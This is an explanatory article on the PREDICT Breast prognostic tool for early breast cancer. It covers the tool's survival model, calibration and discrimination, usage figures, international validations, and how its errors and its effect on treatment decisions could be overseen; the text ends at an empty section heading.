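# Clinical decision-support tools in worldwide use and the oversight they require

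## What a prognostic tool does and how one came to be used worldwide

A clinical decision-support tool is software that helps a clinician and a patient make a medical decision. Many are prognostic, meaning that they use a patient's characteristics, such as age or tumour size, to estimate the probability of a future outcome, such as death within ten years. Doctors in many countries consult some of these tools tens of thousands of times a month, often through a free website run by a small academic team. Overseeing such a tool means checking whether its predictions are accurate for the people who receive them, correcting it when they are not, and establishing who must do this work.

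PREDICT Breast, from the University of Cambridge, is one of the most widely used prognostic tools. It estimates survival after surgery for early breast cancer, and how much further treatment, called adjuvant treatment, would improve it. A woman who has had a breast tumour removed, and whose cancer has not spread to other organs, must decide with her oncologist whether to add chemotherapy, which kills cancer cells that the operation may have left behind. Chemotherapy also causes nausea, fatigue and a higher risk of infection, and it does not help women whom the operation has already cured. No test identifies those women with certainty, so PREDICT Breast uses data from thousands of earlier patients to estimate how many in every hundred women with similar tumours would live another ten years, and how many more would do so with chemotherapy.

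### What the clinician enters and what comes back

The clinician fills in a web form. *External validation of PREDICT Breast v3.1 for overall survival in international cohorts* (Verheul, Doornkamp and colleagues, 2026) lists the fields for version 3.1, the current public version. They include the woman's age, whether she smokes, the tumour's size, the number of lymph nodes that contain cancer, whether screening or symptoms led to the diagnosis, and the tumour's grade, a score from 1 to 3 for how abnormal the cells look under a microscope.

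Four more fields concern proteins in the tumour. One is the oestrogen receptor (ER). A tumour whose cells carry this receptor is ER-positive and can respond to hormone therapy; otherwise it is ER-negative. The other three are the progesterone receptor, HER2 (the target of the drug trastuzumab) and Ki-67, a marker of how fast the cells divide. The clinician may enter "unknown" for these three and for the route of detection, but must fill in the rest of the tumour data.

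The treatments come next: hormone therapy, chemotherapy, radiotherapy, trastuzumab and bisphosphonates (bone-strengthening drugs for women past the menopause). The page then shows how many women out of a hundred with these characteristics would be alive at 5, 10 and 15 years, first with surgery alone and then with each treatment added. Most clinicians base their decisions on the ten-year figure, according to *PREDICT breast v4.0*, a paper on a newer version of the model. In an example from *Predicting better*, a 2021 University of Cambridge feature, 93 per cent of women would be alive ten years after surgery alone. All further treatments together could save at most seven in a hundred such women, and some of those seven would die of something other than breast cancer.

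### The survival model

According to Anglia Ruskin University's *New model could reduce reliance on chemotherapy*, the developers used good registry data and traditional statistics, with no artificial intelligence. The tool is built on a Cox model, a standard method for analysing how long people survive. The model starts from a baseline hazard, the death rate over time for a reference patient. Each characteristic of a real patient multiplies that rate by a factor called the hazard ratio.

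*An updated PREDICT breast cancer prognostic model* (Grootes, Wishart and Pharoah, 2024) reports the estimates for version 3.0. In ER-positive disease, each step up in grade roughly doubles the rate of death from breast cancer, while detection at screening lowers it by about 27 per cent. In ER-negative disease, a step up in grade raises the rate by only about 40 per cent. Because the two kinds of tumour behave so differently, the developers fitted a separate model to each, with its own baseline hazard.

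The factor for tumour size follows a curve. The curve that best fitted the ER-positive data rose until 7.4 centimetres and then fell, which would mean that beyond that size, larger tumours are less dangerous. Grootes and colleagues could think of a biological reason (a tumour that grows very large without spreading may be a less aggressive one), but only 414 of their ER-positive patients had tumours above 7.5 centimetres, and 80 of those had died of the disease. They chose a curve that levels off instead. The prediction for a woman with a very large tumour therefore rests partly on their judgement of what was plausible.

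Candido dos Reis, Wishart and colleagues (2017), in *An updated PREDICT breast cancer prognostication and treatment benefit prediction model*, set out the arithmetic for version 2, and version 3 follows a similar approach. Multiply each characteristic by its weight and add up the results to get a prognostic index, PI. The probability of dying of breast cancer by time *t*, if nothing else could kill the patient, is then

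H_B = 1 − exp(−e^PI × B_t)

where B_t is the baseline hazard added up from the start to time *t*. To put invented numbers to it: if the reference patient has built up a hazard of 0.05 after ten years, and this woman's characteristics multiply it by four, the product is 0.20 and her risk is 1 − e^(−0.20), or 18 per cent.

Another Cox model gives H_O, the equivalent probability for all other causes of death. The causes compete, since a woman who dies of a stroke in the fourth year cannot die of breast cancer in the sixth. Her actual risk of dying of breast cancer is therefore H_B × (1 − H_O). If H_B is 18 per cent and H_O is 6 per cent, that risk is about 17 per cent.

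This second model uses only age, smoking, and the harm that chemotherapy and radiotherapy themselves can do. It leaves out other illnesses because, as Grootes and colleagues explain, the English cancer registry lacks that information. Two non-smokers of 75 with identical tumours and treatment therefore get the same prediction even if one of them has heart failure. Farmer, Pearson and colleagues (2021), in *Redevelopment of the Predict*, surveyed 75 clinicians at a British breast cancer meeting in 2016 and asked what they would like to borrow from other prognostic tools. Other illnesses came up most often, in 20 answers.

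The developers fixed the effects of chemotherapy and hormone therapy at values from the Early Breast Cancer Trialists' Collaborative Group, which pools the results of randomised trials, rather than estimating them from registry records. Doctors tend to give chemotherapy to the women with the worst outlook, so simply comparing treated and untreated patients in those records could make the drug look useless or even harmful.

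### From a risk to a decision

Trials of this kind yield a relative effect, a proportional cut in the death rate. A patient needs to know the absolute benefit: the number of percentage points by which treatment raises her own chance of survival. That depends on how much risk she had to begin with. Suppose chemotherapy cuts the breast cancer death rate by a quarter, and leave other causes of death aside. These invented cases then follow:

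| Ten-year risk of breast cancer death without chemotherapy | Risk with chemotherapy | Absolute benefit | Usual advice in Cambridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 6.1% | 1.9 points | No chemotherapy |
| 16% | 12.3% | 3.7 points | Discuss with the patient |
| 30% | 23.5% | 6.5 points | Chemotherapy |

The last column follows a guideline that the Cambridge Breast Unit, the hospital service where the tool began, adopted in 2004. According to the University of Cambridge's *PREDICT*, a case study of the tool's influence, the unit does not recommend chemotherapy when the benefit is below 3 points. Between 3 and 5 points, it regards benefits and harms as equivalent and discusses them with the patient, and above 5 it recommends treatment. The lower threshold was set at 3 points because many physicians thought that benefit enough to justify the side effects. Grootes and colleagues word the rule more softly,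 as what doctors would usually advise, and translate the three bands into approximate ten-year risks of breast cancer death of under 15 per cent, 15 to 20 per cent, and over 20 per cent.

These thresholds are a local convention that predates PREDICT by six years and is not part of the model. Another hospital or a patient could choose different ones. But where a unit uses them, a small error in the prediction can change the advice, because women with predicted benefits of 2.8 and 3.2 points have almost the same prospects but fall on different sides of a threshold. Farmer and colleagues observed a meeting of the Cambridge team, where specialists agree on recommendations and spend around three minutes on each patient. They noted that the site was most useful when the predicted gain was between 3 and 5 per cent. An error of a point or two also matters most in that range.

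### Ranking patients and getting their risks right

Statisticians check two properties of a prognostic model, discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients who have the outcome above those who do not. Statisticians usually summarise it with the AUC, or "area under the curve". Candido dos Reis and colleagues define this as the probability that, given one randomly chosen patient who died and one who survived, the model gave the higher risk to the one who died. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 is a perfect ranking. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and what later happens. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 in every 100 women with a predicted risk of 20 per cent die.

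A model can do well on the first and badly on the second. Imagine 300 women, 100 each at low, middle and high risk, of whom 1, 8 and 30 die within ten years. A model had predicted risks of 2, 16 and 60 per cent. It put the groups in the right order, and its AUC is 0.78, exactly what a model with the correct risks would score, because the AUC depends on order alone. Yet every woman received a risk twice as high as the true one. Dividing the 39 observed deaths by the 78 expected gives an O/E ratio of 0.5, where 1 would be ideal. (For deaths, a ratio above 1 would mean that the model had been too optimistic.)

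Under the Cambridge thresholds, and with the same assumed effect of chemotherapy as before, the women in the middle group appear to gain 3.7 points, so the unit would discuss chemotherapy with them. Their true gain is 1.9 points, too small for the unit to recommend it. Some of those hundred women would go through months of treatment for about half the benefit they had been told to expect.

Researchers often describe calibration with two further numbers, an intercept and a slope, which are ideally 0 and 1. Verheul and colleagues explain how to read them. An intercept below 0 means predicted risks are too high overall, and one above 0 means they are too low. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too spread out, with the high risks too high and the low ones too low, while a slope above 1 means they are too close together.

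Calibration is the more important property for a tool whose users act on absolute risks. Vreven, Verheul and colleagues (2025) take the same view in *Comparative validation of PREDICT versions 3.1 and 2.2 for overall survival*. In *PREDICT version 3.1 overestimates survival in older women with breast cancer*, Wolbink, van Bodegom-Vos and colleagues (2026) found that the tool ranked Dutch women of 70 and over moderately well but greatly overestimated their survival.

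### How the tool spread

In 2007 the Cambridge Breast Unit was estimating the benefit of chemotherapy with Adjuvant! Online, a website by the American oncologist Peter Ravdin. The clinicians did not much like it, because it relied on US data. Paul Pharoah, a Cambridge epidemiologist who had trained as a clinician, offered to try building a similar tool with British data. By his account in *Predicting better*, he and a PhD student worked on it at weekends without proper funding, and a colleague built the first web page in his spare time. The team fitted the model to data from just over 5,000 women in the east of England diagnosed with breast cancer from 1999 to 2003, tested it on patients from the West Midlands, and put it online in January 2011.

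The breast unit used both tools side by side through 2010 and 2011. An audit of 200 patients found that the tools led to the same chemotherapy recommendation for 163 women and different ones for 37. The University of Cambridge case study presents the 37 as women who would benefit from the change of tool, but the audit can't establish that because it compared recommendations, not patient outcomes. A separate test on Canadian records gives better support for the change, since PREDICT was better calibrated than the other tool and ranked patients about equally well. The unit used only PREDICT from 2012.

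Other breast units heard of the tool and began using it. One early user, Francisco Candido dos Reis, a clinician in Brazil, wrote to Pharoah and came to Cambridge to work on the refit that became version 2 in 2017. Version 2 included age in the prediction of breast cancer death and removed some jumps in predicted risk. Version 1 had grouped tumours into size bands, so the predicted risk was the same at 18 and 19 millimetres but changed at 20.

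Around the same time, the Winton Centre for Risk and Evidence Communication, a Cambridge group led by the statistician David Spiegelhalter, offered to redesign the website. Nobody had tested whether people understood the original. Farmer and colleagues asked 50 members of the public to read survival figures off the original site's stacked bar chart. For survival without adjuvant treatment, 92 per cent gave the right figure, but only 46 per cent did for survival with hormone therapy and chemotherapy combined. Those who got it wrong gave the increase in survival from the treatment instead of total survival, though the researchers acknowledge that some may have misread the question rather than the chart.

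The new interface went live in 2018. It opens with a plain table for clinicians in a hurry. The Winton Centre for Risk and Evidence Communication's *Predict websites* describes further tabs that give the same numbers as curves, bar charts, icon arrays and text. The icons are abstract shapes because women in a focus group found rows of little human figures too upsetting. Users can also choose to see the uncertainty around the benefit of treatment. However, Vreven and colleagues could not give confidence intervals for the survival prediction because PREDICT does not account for its uncertainty.

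Translations into Spanish, French, Portuguese, Dutch and Chinese followed, and a company licensed the algorithm for its own app, OncoAssist. By early 2020 the site received about 30,000 visits a month.

Official endorsement came during this growth. The American Joint Committee on Cancer (AJCC), which publishes a widely used system for staging tumours, set 13 criteria that a risk model must meet and 3 that would exclude it (Cleveland Clinic, 2016). Reviewers then assessed 30 prognostic tools for breast cancer. Only Adjuvant! Online and PREDICT version 1.2 passed, according to AJCC text quoted in the University of Cambridge's *Improving outcomes in breast cancer by enabling better targeting of chemotherapy*. Adjuvant! Online has since closed.

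In 2018 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidelines for the health service in England, told clinicians to use PREDICT when they plan adjuvant therapy. In its *Rationale and impact*, NICE cites good evidence that the tool is accurate "in most people" and expects little change in practice because most professionals were already using it. NICE's *Recommendations* warn that the tool is less accurate for women under 30 with ER-positive cancer, for women of 70 and over, and for tumours larger than 50 millimetres. Nobody has validated it in men, and the validation studies may have under-represented some ethnic groups.

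Four versions of the model matter for what has happened since:

- Version 2.2 is the last of the line that began with the 2017 refit, and it still relies on patients from 1999 to 2003.
- Version 3.0, from 2024, is a new fit to patients from 2000 to 2017 that also covers radiotherapy and the harms of treatment.
- Version 3.1, also from 2024, has a corrected baseline hazard and was still the latest public version in August 2026.
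- Version 4.0, which its developers described in a 2025 preprint, is a further refit on data from across the United Kingdom.

The endorsements have not kept pace with these releases. The AJCC's reviewers examined version 1.2, and NICE cautions that versions after 2.0 may have different limitations from those it lists. New versions have also not always replaced old ones. The tool's older health-service page, Predict, stayed online with a notice inviting visitors to try the version launched in spring 2024, and Dutch guidelines still recommended version 2.2 when Vreven and colleagues published their comparison in December 2025.

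## Measuring how many decisions depend on the tool

Anyone who oversees PREDICT Breast needs to know how many treatment decisions depend on it, because that number determines how much harm an error could do. Nobody has counted those decisions directly. The available figures are web statistics, which suggest that use grew about tenfold between the early 2010s and 2024.

| Date | Monthly figure | What the source counts | Source |
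|---|---|---|---|
| About 2013 | over 4,000 | hits | University of Cambridge |
| April 2013 | 3,266 | visits | University of Cambridge |
| October 2016 | over 20,000 | times accessed | Candido dos Reis and colleagues |
| After the 2018 redesign | about 30,000 | times used | Winton Centre for Risk and Evidence Communication |
| 2024 | over 40,000 | clinicians and their patients | Anglia Ruskin University |

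The rows use different units, so the growth they show is only approximate. A hit can be a request for any file on a web page, while a visit or session is one stretch of activity in one browser. The 2024 figure counts people, so if it includes the doctor and the patient separately, 40,000 people could mean 20,000 consultations.

Use has also moved abroad. In the first two years or so, 70 per cent of visits came from the United Kingdom, but by October 2019 the UK supplied only about a quarter of sessions. University of Cambridge's *Improving medical risk communication for cancer patients, clinicians and the general public* lists 7,900 sessions from the UK that month, 4,400 from the United States, and between 2,000 and 2,500 each from Australia, the Netherlands and Japan. The university also reports use in over 200 countries, but a single visit is enough to add a country to that list, which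 must include territories because the United Nations has only 193 members.

### Why visits are not decisions

Some visits to the site involve no decision. Students try the form, and doctors enter the same woman's details twice, once for the team meeting and again in the clinic. For *Immunohistochemical Breast Cancer Profiling Among Iraqi Women*, researchers entered their study patients' details by hand. Patients also use the site on their own. In *Predict Breast Tool Online*, a Mayo Clinic forum post, briarrose (2025) described entering her own details after a double mastectomy, when she was already taking hormone therapy. She then read that the tool did not apply to her case.

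The web counter does not include decisions made with copies of the algorithm elsewhere. The OncoAssist app contains one copy, and Evidencio, a platform for medical calculators, hosts another. General practice software in England likewise contains a copy of QRISK2, a calculator for heart disease. A counter that relies on cookies would also miss sessions from users who don't have them enabled. On PREDICT Prostate, a sister site for prostate cancer, the University of Cambridge recorded about 1,700 sessions in December 2020, and fewer than a third came from users with cookies enabled.

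Doctors diagnose breast cancer in more than 55,000 women a year in the UK, or about 4,600 a month. Even if the tool had been used for all 4,600 in October 2019, including those it is not meant for, their first consultations would account for at most 58 per cent of that month's 7,900 UK sessions.

The operators of FRAX, a University of Sheffield tool that estimates a person's ten-year probability of breaking a bone, use a better method, which is to count completed calculations instead of visits. In *Worldwide uptake of FRAX*, Kanis, Johansson and colleagues (2013) assigned these calculations to countries by internet address, then added an allowance for those done on bone scanners, phones and handheld devices. Informal polls suggested that a quarter of calculations happened away from the website, but in Japan 71 per cent of surveyed doctors used handheld calculators. The total came to 2.39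 million calculations in a year, from 173 countries. Ten countries accounted for more than 80 per cent of them, and Benin, Burundi and Niger for one each.

Kanis and colleagues describe multiplying the web count by 1.25 to allow for calculations done elsewhere. But if those make up a quarter of all calculations, the web count is three quarters of the total, and the multiplier should be 1 ÷ 0.75, or about 1.33.

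PREDICT's operators could adapt this method. They would count completed calculations on every live version of the site, treat near-identical entries in one session as one patient, and ask licensees for their own counts. A one-question form, shown to a sample of users, could ask whether the entry concerns a patient who is deciding on treatment now. That gives

decisions = (web calculations × share that are separate patients × share with a decision pending) + decisions made with other copies

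Even this count covers only decisions in which somebody consulted the tool. To learn how many depended on it, the operators would need a sample of hospital records showing the predicted benefit, the team's recommendation and the treatment each woman received.

Surveys of doctors cost less but are cruder, because a doctor who consults a tool for every patient and one who opens it twice a year both count as users. In 2019, 58 of 100 breast cancer oncologists surveyed in India reported using PREDICT. An earlier American survey, cited in *Oncologist use of the Adjuvant! model for risk communication*, found that 44 per cent of community oncologists and 78 per cent of clinical research oncologists used Adjuvant! Online.

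### What scale changes

Oncologists who rely on their own judgement also make errors, but these differ from one doctor to the next. One may overrate the benefit of chemotherapy by two points while a colleague underrates it by two. If 400 oncologists make independent errors with a standard deviation (a typical size) of 2 points, their average error is only about 2 ÷ √400, or 0.1 points. If all 400 instead use a tool that overstates the benefit by one point, their average error is one point, and adding more doctors does not reduce it.

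A shared error is also harder to notice. A woman who asks a second oncologist for an opinion may hear a different answer, which tells her the matter is uncertain. If both oncologists consult the same website, they will probably agree even if it is wrong, and she has no reason to doubt them.

This argument has limits. Doctors learn from the same guidelines, so their errors are not really independent. Errors that cancel in an average still harm individual patients, and a tool with a small shared error may do less damage than doctors with large scattered ones. A shared error can also be corrected for everyone at once if somebody finds it.

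An illustrative calculation gives a sense of the numbers. Suppose that people use the tool 30,000 times a month, that a third of those uses accompany a real decision, and that in 5 per cent of those decisions the predicted benefit lies within one point of a treatment threshold:

30,000 × 1/3 × 0.05 = 500

A one-point error could then change up to 500 decisions a month, or 6,000 a year. The true number would probably be lower, because an error that inflates the benefit would move only the women just below the threshold above it. If half of the 500 were below it, 250 would cross. Some doctors and patients would also not follow the threshold.

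An error of one percentage point in the estimated benefit is fairly large. If chemotherapy cuts the breast cancer death rate by a quarter, as in the earlier examples, the tool's estimate of a woman's ten-year risk would have to be off by four to five points for its estimate of her benefit to be off by one.

### The developers' estimate

The University of Cambridge estimates that between 2013 and 2020, PREDICT led doctors in the UK to offer chemotherapy to about 7,500 women who would not otherwise have been offered it, and spared about 11,000 women chemotherapy they did not need. These estimates come from case studies for the Research Excellence Framework, a national assessment that rewards universities for showing that their research has influenced the wider world.

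The estimate is the product of two numbers. One comes from the Cambridge audit of 200 patients, in which the two tools disagreed on 37 women. PREDICT favoured chemotherapy for 15 of them (7.5 per cent of the 200), and Adjuvant! Online favoured it for the other 22 (11 per cent). The other number is 100,000 women, based on the assumption that clinicians used PREDICT for a quarter of the 400,000 new breast cancer cases in the period. The university calls this assumption conservative, citing around 330,000 UK sessions. That is about 0.3 patients per session, close to the one third in the illustrative calculation.

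Even if the 100,000 is right, the audit is too small to give precise results. With 15 and 22 patients out of 200, the 95 per cent confidence intervals run from about 4,600 to 12,000 women offered chemotherapy and from about 7,400 to 16,000 spared it. Those ranges account only for sampling error, and they assume that one hospital's patients in 2010 and 2011 resemble the whole country's over the following seven years.

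A bigger problem is that the audit compared PREDICT with another website, so it cannot show what doctors would have advised without either. It also compared only recommendations, so it cannot show which women had chemotherapy as a result. The total of 18,500 is best read as a rough guess at how often the two tools would have disagreed.

The claimed savings are weaker still. The university's figures give a net reduction of 3,500 courses of chemotherapy (11,000 minus 7,500), but another University of Cambridge case study bases its savings on 4,500. That case study also credits PREDICT Prostate with saving the health service about £46 million a year. The calculation takes 19,000 UK visitors to the website, 35 per cent of whom are assumed to have decided against radical treatment such as removal of the prostate, and multiplies by about £7,000 an operation. But elsewhere in the case study, the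 19,000 are users from over 110 countries, counted over 20 months. The 35 per cent comes from a trial in which men became less likely to choose radical treatment, which does not mean that they all turned it down.

### Independent evidence that tools change decisions

Studies with a comparison group give better evidence, and their results are mixed. The review *Communicating prognosis to women with early breast cancer* describes a randomised trial of an early version of Adjuvant! Online in 432 women. Among those with less severe tumours, 58.3 per cent of the Adjuvant! group chose adjuvant therapy, compared with 86.8 per cent of the others. More women with severe tumours chose the therapy. In a second trial, the tool made hardly any difference.

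*Does Pre-Emptive Availability of PREDICT 2.1 Results Change Ordering Practices* (Awan, Saunders and colleagues, 2024) followed 602 women at six cancer centres in Ontario who had ER-positive, HER2-negative tumours with little or no spread to the lymph nodes. The researchers recorded usual practice for six months. They then gave the doctors a teaching session, and for the next six months staff supplied the PREDICT result before each consultation. The researchers expected this to halve orders for Oncotype DX, a genetic test of the tumour that costs about 4,000 US dollars. The share of patients for whom doctors ordered the test went from 48.0 to 44.1 per cent, and the number of women who had chemotherapy did not change significantly.

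Yet most of the doctors said that PREDICT influenced their recommendations. One possible reason for the mismatch is that 52.5 per cent already used the tool before the researchers supplied it, so the study measured the effect of a moderate increase in its use rather than of its introduction. Another is that few of these patients were near the threshold for treatment. The predicted benefit was 1 point or less for 57 per cent of them and above 3 points for only 5.8 per cent. Doctors may also overestimate how much a tool influences them, which is a reason to measure reliance from treatment records as well as questionnaires.

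In the Ontario figures, 37 per cent of these women had a predicted benefit between 1 and 3 points. Depending on how many of them had a benefit above 2 points, the share within a point of the Cambridge threshold could be well over the 5 per cent used in the illustrative calculation.

*Effect of PREDICT on chemotherapy/trastuzumab recommendations in HER2-positive patients* compares PREDICT's estimates with the Cambridge team's actual recommendations for 109 women. Doctors diagnosed these women between January 2007 and October 2011, but PREDICT went online only in January 2011. Agreement would therefore mostly show that the team had separately arrived at recommendations consistent with PREDICT's estimates.

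### Tools with many more users

The FRAX website gets roughly seven to ten times PREDICT's traffic. By September 2026 its counter had passed 53 million since June 2011, or about 290,000 a month. The site labels these as individuals, but Kanis and colleagues describe a counter of calculations, so a person assessed twice probably counts twice. *An overview of the use of the fracture risk assessment tool (FRAX)* (Schini, Johansson and colleagues, 2023) notes that web figures miss use through scanners, apps and some electronic record systems. It also reports that access fell by an average of 58 per cent during the COVID-19 pandemic, which suggests that much of the traffic comes from clinical work. *Barriers and solutions for global access to osteoporosis management* (Harvey, Al‑Daghri and colleagues, 2025) counts over 100 clinical guidelines that include FRAX.

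Assistants built on language models, which answer a doctor's typed question in prose, have grown much faster. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports on OpenEvidence, an assistant that draws on medical journals. OpenEvidence's monthly active users in the United States rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and clinicians sent it 270 million queries over that time. About 52 per cent of the queries concerned clinical decisions. In April 2026, clinicians consulted it during nearly 27 million patient encounters, according to an NBC News report relayed in Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026). That is several hundred times PREDICT's monthly use, though PREDICT's use is counted in web visits rather than patient encounters. The number may rise further because the company now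 offers to build the assistant into hospitals' electronic records without charge (Hughes, 2026, *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*).

The repeated-error argument applies to these assistants too, but their errors are harder to find than those in a formula such as PREDICT. To check PREDICT, a statistician can run thousands of past patients' records through it and compare predicted deaths with actual ones. The formula always gives the same answer for the same entries, and the statistician can measure how far it overestimates or underestimates deaths and identify the patients affected, such as women over 70.

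An assistant's reply may discuss several drugs, recommend one and leave out an interaction with a medicine the patient already takes. No single later event shows whether such a reply was right. Specialists have to read it and judge each claim, and they may disagree. Another language model can grade replies faster, but its grades can differ systematically from the specialists'. A good result on one set of questions may not carry over to the same questions in different words. An error may appear only when a doctor mentions two particular conditions together, and the patients it has affected are hard to list.

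The systematic review *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform* found only eleven evaluations up to January 2026. According to a French-language summary, *OpenEvidence* (2026), the large study of OpenEvidence's users did not measure whether the answers were correct or what happened to patients, and three of its authors work for the company. Depending on the specialty, between 35 and 88 per cent of questions fell outside the doctor's own field, where the doctor is least able to spot a wrong answer.

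## Testing the tool in each country and patient group

The developers fitted PREDICT Breast to patients in England, but most of its users now live abroad. Survival after breast cancer differs between countries because patients, treatments and general death rates differ, so a prediction that is accurate in England may be wrong in another country. Researchers check this through external validation, in which they run the finished model on patient records that the developers did not use to build it and compare the predictions with what happened.

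### How researchers run a validation

Testing starts with finding suitable records. A national cancer registry is the best source because it covers nearly every patient, whereas a hospital's files cover only the people it treated and may miss deaths that happen elsewhere. The number of deaths in the records matters more than the number of women. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) gives a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 patients in the smaller outcome group, which in early breast cancer is usually the women who died. If one woman in ten dies within five years, reaching 200 deaths requires records that follow 2,000 women for five years.

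The researchers then apply the tool's inclusion rules. PREDICT covers women aged 25 to 85 with invasive cancer that has not spread to distant organs, and its developers built it on data from women whose first treatment was surgery. That last condition excludes anyone who had chemotherapy before the operation (neoadjuvant treatment). Vreven and colleagues report that neoadjuvant treatment in the Netherlands rose from 9 per cent in 2005 to 51 per cent in 2023, so a test that follows the rules covers a shrinking and less typical share of patients. Users can still enter these excluded patients on the website, where the instructions are to give the tumour's size before chemotherapy. Verheul and colleagues could not test how well that works because their records lacked this measurement.

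Registries rarely hold all the data a tool needs. Smoking status was missing from the Dutch and Swedish data. Verheul and colleagues assumed that 15 per cent of women smoked, while Wolbink and colleagues, who studied Dutch women of 70 and over, entered all of them as non-smokers because they estimated that only 3 to 6 per cent smoked. A team can check how much such an assumption matters by rerunning the model with the opposite value. When Wolbink and colleagues entered every woman as a smoker, the tool's overestimate of ten-year survival fell from 12.1 to 7.9 percentage points, so even this implausible assumption removed only about a third of the error. They also had no record of how each tumour was found and assumed that symptoms had led to its detection. Assuming screening instead raised the overestimate to 14.4 points.

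Some records also lacked tumour details that the form requires. Wolbink and colleagues left those women out. Verheul and colleagues used multiple imputation, which fills each gap several times with plausible values based on similar patients. The spread between the filled-in versions reflects the uncertainty. For *Evaluating PREDICT and developing outcome prediction models in early-onset breast cancer*, Basmadjian, Xu and colleagues (2025) had only a broad size category for each tumour in Alberta, so they drew a random size in millimetres from within it. Random errors in size make a model look worse than it would in a clinic, where the doctor knows the real size.

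The test must also use the exact version that doctors use. Vreven's and Verheul's teams got the code from Paul Pharoah, the tool's developer. Wolbink's team wrote their own script from published code and checked the script's output against the website for a small set of cases. Version 3.0 takes the year of diagnosis into account, so a researcher who runs records from 2005 with a recent year entered will get survival figures that are too high and may wrongly blame the model.

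Researchers then compare the tool's predictions with observed survival. Many women in a registry have not yet been followed for the full five or ten years, so researchers usually use the Kaplan–Meier method, which counts each woman only for the time she was under observation. Treating everyone without a recorded death as a survivor overstates survival. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) seem to have done this in *Insights into the performance of PREDICT tool*, a test on 5,424 women at a hospital in Wenzhou, China. Half of the women had been followed for less than 58 months. The paper reports that 94.9 per cent survived five years, which is above its own Kaplan–Meier interval of 92.8 to 94.3 per cent.

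The O/E ratio puts the comparison in one number. For the Dutch women of 70 and over, version 3.1 predicted an average five-year survival of 81.6 per cent, and 74.4 per cent survived. Turning both into deaths gives

O/E = (100 − 74.4) ÷ (100 − 81.6) = 25.6 ÷ 18.4 = 1.39

For every 100 deaths the tool predicted, 139 women died. At ten years the figure was lower, at 130, although the gap between predicted and actual survival had grown from 7.2 to 12.1 percentage points. Many more women had died by then, so the larger gap was a smaller proportion of the deaths. Reporting only one of these measures can make the tool's error appear to shrink or grow over time.

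Finally, the researchers repeat the comparison in subgroups, which they should define by facts known on the day of the prediction. Chen and colleagues also examined women whose cancer later spread, and found that version 3.0 had overestimated their survival by 10.6 per cent. Even an accurate tool would overestimate survival in this group, because nobody knows at the time of surgery which women will relapse, and those who do fare worse than the average for similar patients.

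### Results by country

The table gives the main results for recent versions. The figures for whole national populations and for Slovenia come from Verheul and colleagues, and the comparison of two versions comes from Vreven and colleagues. *Validation of the postoperative prognostication tool PREDICT version 2.2 and 3.0* (Hashiguchi, Kouno and colleagues, 2026) reports a test at the National Cancer Center Hospital in Tokyo. The American test used SEER, a group of US cancer registries. *PREDICT v3.0 outperforms v2.2 in young (25–40 years) breast cancer patients* (Lundgren, Frediksson and colleagues, 2026) quotes the American test's calibration figures and supplies the row on young Swedish women.

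| Cohort | Version | Calibration | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, 221,636 women | 3.1 | 10 years: intercept 0.13, slope 1.01 | 0.75 |
| Sweden, 84,928 women | 3.1 | 10 years: intercept 0.04, slope 1.05 | 0.75 |
| Slovenia, 341 women with lobular cancer | 3.1 | 10 years: intercept 0.02, slope 1.03 | 0.78 |
| Netherlands, 101,282 women | 2.2 | 10-year survival: predicted 75.2%, observed 76.8% | 0.768 |
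| The same women | 3.1 | 10-year survival: predicted 78.7%, observed 76.8% | 0.775 |
| Netherlands, 11,041 women of 70 and over | 3.1 | 10-year survival: predicted 60.3%, observed 48.2% | 0.76 |
| Japan, one hospital, 2,980 women | 3.0 | 5-year survival: ER-positive, predicted 95.5%, observed 98.8%; ER-negative, predicted 86.9%, observed 95.8% | mostly above 0.80 |
| Mainland China, one hospital, 5,424 women | 3.0 | 5-year survival: predicted 93.0%, observed 94.9% | 0.756 |
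| United States, SEER registries | 3.0 | 10-year deaths: 8% too few predicted in ER-positive disease, 2% too many in ER-negative | 0.77 (ER-positive), 0.74 (ER-negative) |
| Alberta, 1,467 women under 40 | 2.1 | 5-year deaths: predicted 13.8%, observed 11.4% | 0.78 |
| Sweden, 3,015 women of 40 and under | 3.0 | average error 0.7 points at 5 years, 5.1 at 10 | 0.81 at 5 years, 0.67 at 10 |

The AUC is similar nearly everywhere, so the tool ranks patients about as well in Sweden as in China. Calibration varies much more. Van Calster and colleagues describe the same pattern for prediction models in general.

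Calibration is good for the Dutch and Swedish populations as a whole. An intercept of 0.13 means a woman with a predicted ten-year risk of 20 per cent has a true risk of about 22 per cent. Verheul and colleagues suggest that the small difference between the two countries may come from background mortality, since Swedes live longer, or from hormone therapy, which 73 per cent of the Swedish patients received, compared with 51 per cent of the Dutch.

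In the Japanese study, version 3.0 predicted far too many deaths. For ER-positive disease it predicted 4.5 deaths per hundred women when 1.2 occurred, nearly four times as many, and for ER-negative disease it predicted 13.1 when 4.2 occurred. A doctor who relied on these predictions could greatly overstate what chemotherapy would achieve. Hashiguchi and colleagues call the performance satisfactory, and the ER-positive result does look better when expressed as survival, with 95.5 per cent predicted and 98.8 per cent observed. However, the study covered a single specialist hospital, whose patients may be healthier than most in Japan, and only 96 of them had died by the tenth year.

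Hashiguchi and colleagues summarise other Asian results, which differ between countries. Version 2.2 underestimated five-year survival in 2,783 Indian women, predicting 90.0 per cent against an observed 94.8. Its prediction for 355 Malaysian women was almost exact, at 75.8 per cent against 75.2, so no single correction for "Asian patients" would suit both groups.

Few of these tests were run by complete outsiders. Pharoah is an author of the Japanese and American studies, the Dutch comparison of versions, and the study by Verheul and colleagues. He receives a share of the fees that companies pay to license PREDICT. Two of Wolbink's co-authors helped to develop PORTRET, a competing tool for older patients, and Wolbink receives support from a grant for bringing PORTRET into practice. An overseer should want people with no stake in either tool to analyse the same records, though these interests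 don't make the existing results wrong.

### Errors that cancel in the average

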